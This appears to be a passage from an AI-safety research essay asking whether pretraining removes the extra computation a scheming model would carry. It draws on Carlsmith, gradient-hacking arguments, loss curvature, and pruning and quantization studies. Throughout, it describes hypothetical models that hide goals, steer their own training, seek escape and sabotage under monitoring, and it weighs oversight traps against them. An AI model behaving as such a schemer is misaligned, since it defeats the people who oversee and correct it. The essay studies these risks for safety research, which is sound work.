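3. Training removes a fault only if it can resolve it, meaning that the fault's effect on the loss stands out from the noise between batches.
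4. Pretraining stops with far more loss than that still to remove.
5. So pretraining doesn't select against schemers.

Step 4 has the best support, since every fit to Hoffmann's data puts Chinchilla's gap at more than a thousand times the loss penalty from the schemer's extra computation. Steps 1 and 2 rest on a hazy estimate and a rough conversion, but the penalty would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. The move to step 5 is the weak point because it assumes that training removes faults roughly from largest to smallest, so that any fault smaller than the remaining loss must still be there. Even if step 5 is true, it means only that pretraining doesn't select against schemers, not that it favours them.

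### How much slack training allows

Carlsmith writes that expecting training to avoid a schemer because of its extra computation means assuming that training is sensitive to a saving of 0.1 percent of the computation. The rival argument, that training favours schemers because their goals are simpler, assumes sensitivity to a saving of 0.0001 percent of the parameters. He doubts that training is that sensitive in either case, so he thinks early stopping could outweigh both effects.

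Carlsmith also admits that he can't make the idea of slack much more precise and that it may turn out to be misleading. Still, he leans towards wanting less slack, because that would give more confidence about what kind of model training will produce. He suspects it is wishful thinking to hope that loose training will happen to produce a well-behaved model.

Less slack in training would also count against some models that aren't schemers. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to help with science that develops a general curiosity, which strict training would tend to remove because it sometimes distracts the model from the task. Strict training also can't separate two goals that earn the same score. If every gold object in training is a coin, a model with the goal of getting gold things and one with the goal of getting gold coins score equally well.

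*Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, from the AI risk blog Cold Takes, relies on low slack to reach a pessimistic conclusion. It argues that anyone who expects a powerful model not to aim at whatever scores well in training is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. Researchers would need to predict such shortfalls correctly many times before the claim was convincing.

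Other writers see low slack as a reason for optimism. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that if an AI is secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent will dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. But his objection concerns future AI that learns more like a brain. He finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models, and many pessimistic ones too. Sam Marks, commenting on the essay, agrees that gradient-based training makes it harder for a model to keep any reasoning that doesn't improve its performance. But he doesn't think anyone understands neural networks well enough to treat this as strong evidence against models hiding their goals.

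The most detailed case for low slack is *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture. It concerns a part of a network that tries to steer its own training, which is more than a schemer has to do. Gradient descent computes how every weight affects the loss and adjusts all the weights at once, so no part of the network can shield itself. It also keeps no record of past usefulness, so having lowered the loss earlier doesn't protect a circuit. The essay concludes that gradient descent "leaves no slack", except in very flat regions of the loss, where an unwanted circuit could last for an entire training run. It bases this view partly on failed attempts to build such a circuit by hand.

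### Convergence one direction at a time

The exception for flat regions shows why step 5 doesn't follow. How quickly gradient descent removes a fault depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction that would fix it, and much less on how many nats the fault adds to the loss.

The valley used earlier to explain gradient noise, with loss ½hx², can have several directions, each with its own curvature h. Without that noise, each step multiplies x, the distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate. After n steps, the loss in that direction is (1 − ηh)^(2n) of its starting value, and this fraction is the same whatever the starting value was.

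The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and an error variance of 0.001 in every direction, both chosen only for illustration. The last column gives the number of steps after which the slope's accumulated effect exceeds the accumulated noise, for a fault that raises the loss by 0.00003 nats.

| Curvature | Loss left after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Steps until the pull exceeds the noise |
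|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 14% | 0% | 1,700 |
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 170,000 |

Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps. Its flattest direction starts with 0.1 nats of loss to remove. A schemer's extra computation lies in the steepest direction and adds 0.00003 nats. Training removes the extra computation within the first hundred steps, but the run ends with 0.082 nats left in the flattest direction, about 2,700 times what the extra computation added. Measured by its convergence gap, the run is as unfinished as Chinchilla.

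If the wasted computation is in the flattest direction instead, 82 percent of it remains at the end of the run, which is too short for the pull toward removing it to stand out from the noise. The total remaining loss is almost identical in the two cases, so you can't tell from it whether the waste survived.

Noise adds up to 0.000026 nats of loss in the steepest direction, nearly as much as the wasted computation does. But the noise doesn't preserve the waste, because the weight fluctuates around the value it would have without the waste.

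When the loss is a sum over many directions with widely spread curvatures, it can fall roughly like a power law, as real loss curves do. The steep directions converge early, and the flat ones account for most of the remaining gap. Chinchilla's 0.075 nats may therefore come largely from things that are slow to learn, such as rare facts, and be a poor measure of small faults elsewhere.

The example is much simpler than a real network, where curvature changes during training and directions interact. Optimizers also change the effective curvature. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can move about as fast as one with a large gradient. Conjecture's essay argues that optimizers that correct better for curvature would keep unneeded computation from persisting in flat regions of the loss, and Muon and SOAP are steps toward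 such optimizers. Nobody has measured how steep the loss would be in the direction that removes a schemer's reasoning, and the argument depends more on that steepness than on the convergence gap.

### Following a gradient and choosing among runs

The variation in loss between random seeds is also the wrong comparison. It would matter if training meant making many finished models and keeping the one with the lowest loss. That process would have difficulty selecting for a difference of 0.00003 nats, because the losses of identical recipes vary by at least ten times as much in most experiments. Genetic algorithms are closer to this process, since they make altered copies of a model and keep those that score well. Conjecture argues that they would leave much more room for unwanted circuits than gradient descent does, because a harmful part can survive alongside a helpful one as long as the whole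 model improves.

Gradient descent trains one model rather than comparing finished ones, so differences between runs in starting weights and data order don't enter into its steps. The relevant noise is the batch-to-batch variation in the gradient for a particular direction, which averages out over the steps. In the table, the fault in the steepest direction raises the loss by the same 0.00003 nats as the other faults, but 17 steps are enough to resolve it.

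Developers sometimes choose among finished runs, for example when they tune a recipe on small models or discard a failed attempt, but they would never notice a schemer's extra computation that way.

### Waste that disturbs predictions and waste that sits idle

Whether the gradient opposes a wasteful computation depends on how it affects the model's predictions. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that later layers take as input. A schemer's reasoning might leave intermediate results in this list that interfere with the prediction. This interference directly raises the loss, so the gradient pushes against every weight that contributes to it.

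A small disturbance to a model's predictions raises the loss by about half the variance of the changes it makes to the log-probabilities. To raise the loss by 0.00003 nats, it would have to change the probabilities of possible next tokens by typically about 0.8 percent of their values. Gradient descent can remove a disturbance like this by weakening a few connections, so it probably wouldn't survive a long run unless it occurred very rarely.

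Extra computation is harder to remove when it is idle. Suppose a group of neurons works out whether the model should play along with its training, and the rest of the network doesn't use the answer when it predicts ordinary text. Changing those neurons slightly doesn't change the predictions, so the gradient of the loss is zero for their weights. Training the same capacity to do something useful would still lower the loss by 0.00003 nats, but the full reduction would come only at the end of a long rebuilding process. The gradient measures only the slope at the current weights, which can be flat even when a better model exists some distance away.

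Two forces still work against idle computation. One is weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that no gradient restores. With the common weight decay setting of 0.1 and the smaller Olmo 3 model's learning rate schedule, a weight with no gradient would halve about every 42,000 steps and shrink by a factor of about ten billion over 1.4 million steps. The amount of shrinkage depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the decay setting, and hardly at all on how much further the loss could fall. Weight decay is less effective if the idle reasoning shares weights with useful computation, because the gradient then keeps those weights large.

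The other force is reuse, which Pope and Belrose describe. If an idle neuron's activity happens to correlate with the model's remaining errors, the gradient strengthens the neuron's connection to the output. Through that connection, the gradient also reaches the neuron's incoming weights and starts to change what it computes. This effect should be strongest while the model still has a lot to learn, since there are more errors for the neuron to help correct. A large convergence gap could therefore mean more pressure on idle capacity during the run, contrary to the five-step argument.

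A schemer's reasoning may also help it predict. If the model predicts well only because it has concluded that it should, removing the reasoning all at once would make its predictions worse. Gradient descent would first have to strengthen a direct way of predicting well until the reasoning no longer mattered. This seems possible, but it requires a path of small improvements, and the difference in loss between the model with the reasoning and the model without it doesn't show whether such a path exists.

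### What pruning removes

Pruning studies of real networks provide some evidence about how much waste survives training. Researchers remove parts of a trained model and measure how much worse it performs. If it performs almost as well, training had left those parts doing little.

*Accurate Retraining-free Pruning for Pretrained Encoder-based Language Models* (2023) reports that removing 20 percent of OPT-2.7B, a language model from Meta, raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.4 percent. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.004 nats. The main refit predicts that a model with 20 percent fewer parameters would have a loss about 0.020 nats higher. By this rough comparison, the removed part lowered the loss by about a fifth as much as that much capacity normally would. The removed share is also 200 times the share of computation that Carlsmith attributes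 to a schemer's reasoning. The same paper reports that another method raised the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA by more than 30 percent, so a network's apparent redundancy depends heavily on the pruning method.

Removing whole layers does more damage. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, about 350 million parameters, and a perplexity of 19.19 on Wikipedia text. According to *No Free Swap* (2026), skipping any one of three layers that looked nearly interchangeable with others raised its perplexity by 5.1 to 6.5 percent, or 0.05 to 0.06 nats. The main refit predicts that a model with one layer's worth fewer parameters would have a loss only about 0.008 nats higher, so even these layers were contributing to the model's predictions. Skipping two of them raised perplexity by 11.8 percent and skipping all three by 22.3 percent, more than the sum of the separate increases. In a larger model,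 Qwen3-8B, 200 steps of fine-tuning reversed 48 to 60 percent of the increase due to pruning. So part of the damage came from later layers that had been trained to use the missing layer's output, and not from lost capacity.

Removing layers lowers scores more on harder tasks. In one experiment from *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), removing seven layers lowered the average score on six tests of reading and common sense from 75.9 to between 57.7 and 62.5, depending on how the researchers searched for layers to remove. The layers that seemed redundant varied with the text and the objective used to choose them, which suggests that redundancy is not a fixed property of a layer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain single layers sharply lowers performance in mathematics and coding, though a few layers can be removed with little effect.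 The layers that a schemer's reasoning depends on could likewise look idle on the text used for testing, which would make that reasoning hard to find by removing layers.

Some of the redundancy comes from the architecture. *ShortGPT* (2024) finds that when a network normalizes the signal before each layer, as most current models do, each layer's output resembles its input more closely. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a network that normalizes after each layer instead, and removing its early layers does more damage than removing those of an ordinary network.

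Ikeda, Yano and colleagues showed that ordinary networks also have some of their capacity in the wrong place. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), they trained small models from scratch with the feed-forward networks, the parts that process each token separately, removed from some layers and enlarged in the others to keep the total parameter count the same. Putting all the feed-forward networks in the middle 70 percent of layers gave better results than the standard layout on several tasks, while confining them to 10 to 30 percent of layers usually gave worse ones. Gradient descent can't move parameters from one layer to another, so a model with the standard layout could reach its converged loss and still waste computation in this way.

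These studies measure much more waste than a schemer would cause. One layer out of 24 is about 4 percent of the network, or 40 times Carlsmith's 0.1 percent. The studies show that training can leave large parts of a network underused, which supports the conclusion of the five-step argument, but they don't show that the cause was too little training time.

### Whether longer training leaves less to prune

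If unfinished training explained the waste, models trained for longer should have less of it. Experiments on quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits to save memory, provide indirect evidence that they do. A network with a lot of spare capacity should tolerate this rounding well. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that rounding after training raises the loss more for models trained on more text, at every model size tested. For a fixed amount of text, the loss rises less in larger models. Beyond some amount of text, further pretraining makes the rounded model worse even though the original improves. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights.

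*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) finds the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 206 billion tokens. Quantization reduced performance most in models that were small or had been trained on a lot of text.

Quantization changes every weight a little, so it measures general sensitivity and can't identify idle circuits. In the fine-tuning experiments on overtrained models, extra pretraining made networks more fragile under many kinds of disturbance, perhaps because the weights ended up in sharper valleys of the loss. A network could become more fragile while still carrying a few unused circuits. Sharper valleys would also mean steeper slopes, which might help gradient descent remove faults it had been slow to correct. That last effect is a guess, since none of these experiments tracked a particular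 piece of wasted computation through training.

More text doesn't always produce a more compact model either. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) studies pretraining as lossy compression, in which a model first takes in more information about its input and later discards what it doesn't need. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models approached the theoretical limit on this compression. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, did not, although it trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 6,500 per parameter. By that measure, model size mattered more than the number of training tokens per parameter.

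### Whether pretraining is the right place to look

The five-step argument also assumes that a schemer does its extra reasoning during pretraining. That may be wrong, since most pretraining text gives a model no reason to consider escape or to think about its own training. A transformer does the same number of multiplications for every token, but the weights that would support scheming could do other work while it reads a recipe. Scheming might then waste about as few parameters as storing a goal, which Carlsmith estimates takes no more than a millionth of them. Wasting a millionth of Chinchilla's parameters would raise its loss by about 0.00000003 nats, so reducing the loss would put almost no pressure on the model to remove the waste, even if pretraining ran to convergence. Pretraining also wouldn't reinforce the reasoning, and weight decay would erode any weights used only for it.

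Scheming might also first appear in later training, since a model has to understand that it is in training before it can scheme. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. The model may already have a goal that motivates scheming once it understands its situation, or training may turn it into a schemer because that is an easy way to improve its score. In either case, whether the extra computation survives would depend on the optimization pressure in the later stage. We can't get that from pretraining's convergence gap or from scaling laws for next-token prediction. If reinforcement learning has more slack than pretraining, as Carlsmith guesses, the extra computation would have a better chance of surviving there.

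The case for low slack is also weaker in reinforcement learning. Conjecture's essay limits its claims to training on data that the model can't influence. In reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour affects the examples it learns from next, so an unwanted circuit could also persist by influencing those examples.

### Costs under close oversight

The waste could also be much larger than 0.1 percent. Carlsmith thinks a schemer under heavy monitoring faces a difficult balance. If it spends too much effort looking for a chance to escape, it neglects its task and training penalizes it. If it waits too long, it gives people time to make progress on alignment, perhaps with its help. He compares sabotage to spying on the Manhattan Project, where it was easier to pretend to be loyal than to damage the project without getting caught. A liar also has to invent details and keep them consistent, while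 an honest person can rely on the facts. More speculatively, he adds that a model pursuing a distant goal may do its task less well than one with tastes and habits suited to the task, just as a bricklayer who loves the work may outdo one who only wants the pay.

Developers could deliberately make a schemer's extra computation hurt its performance more. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them reason in text that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. He warns that such measures must not make models uncompetitive.

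In the valley example, a fault that raises the loss 50 times as much, by 0.0015 nats, would stand out from the noise after about 3,300 steps in the flattest direction instead of 170,000. It still wouldn't disappear any faster, because the fraction that remains depends only on the curvature. A larger penalty for waste would therefore help most where it directly lowers the model's score, which developers can arrange much more easily in reinforcement learning than in pretraining on web text.

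### How tightly loss constrains what a model learns

One critic of Carlsmith's report rejects a kind of reasoning used on both sides of the debate, in which people describe an algorithm in English, judge that another would get a lower loss, and infer that training will produce the second. The critic doesn't think loss constrains training that tightly, for two reasons. Developers in practice stop training before convergence to use compute efficiently. A model trained on a larger model's outputs can also reach a substantially lower loss than one of the same size trained normally until it converges, so weights for a better model existed that ordinary training didn't find.

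The experiments on small fixed datasets show a similar effect, but they measured validation loss, and distillation helped partly by reducing overfitting. They are therefore weaker evidence that training fails to minimize the loss on its own data. A stronger point is that even the converged loss is only the loss that one training recipe would approach.

A defender of this style of reasoning replied that training balances low loss against how easily gradient descent can find a solution, so one can fix a level of performance and ask which algorithm reaches it most easily. The critic answered that nobody knows whether training selects for that combination of low loss and ease.

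If the critic is right, step 3 is still wrong about how training works, but the speed argument is also much weaker, because a lower loss would no longer be a good reason to expect a non-schemer. Inductive biases, the tendencies of training to prefer some solutions over others with equal loss, would matter more, and they could still make schemers less likely. Some people argue, for example, that training favours short circuits, because a circuit that uses half of a network's layers can fit in many positions, while one that uses every layer can fit in only one. A long chain of reasoning about escape would then be less likely from the start. Carlsmith allows that such a bias could be a separate reason for speed to matter. He says that without this bias, and with a difference in loss too small to distinguish from noise, the probability of scheming depends on what one believed beforehand.
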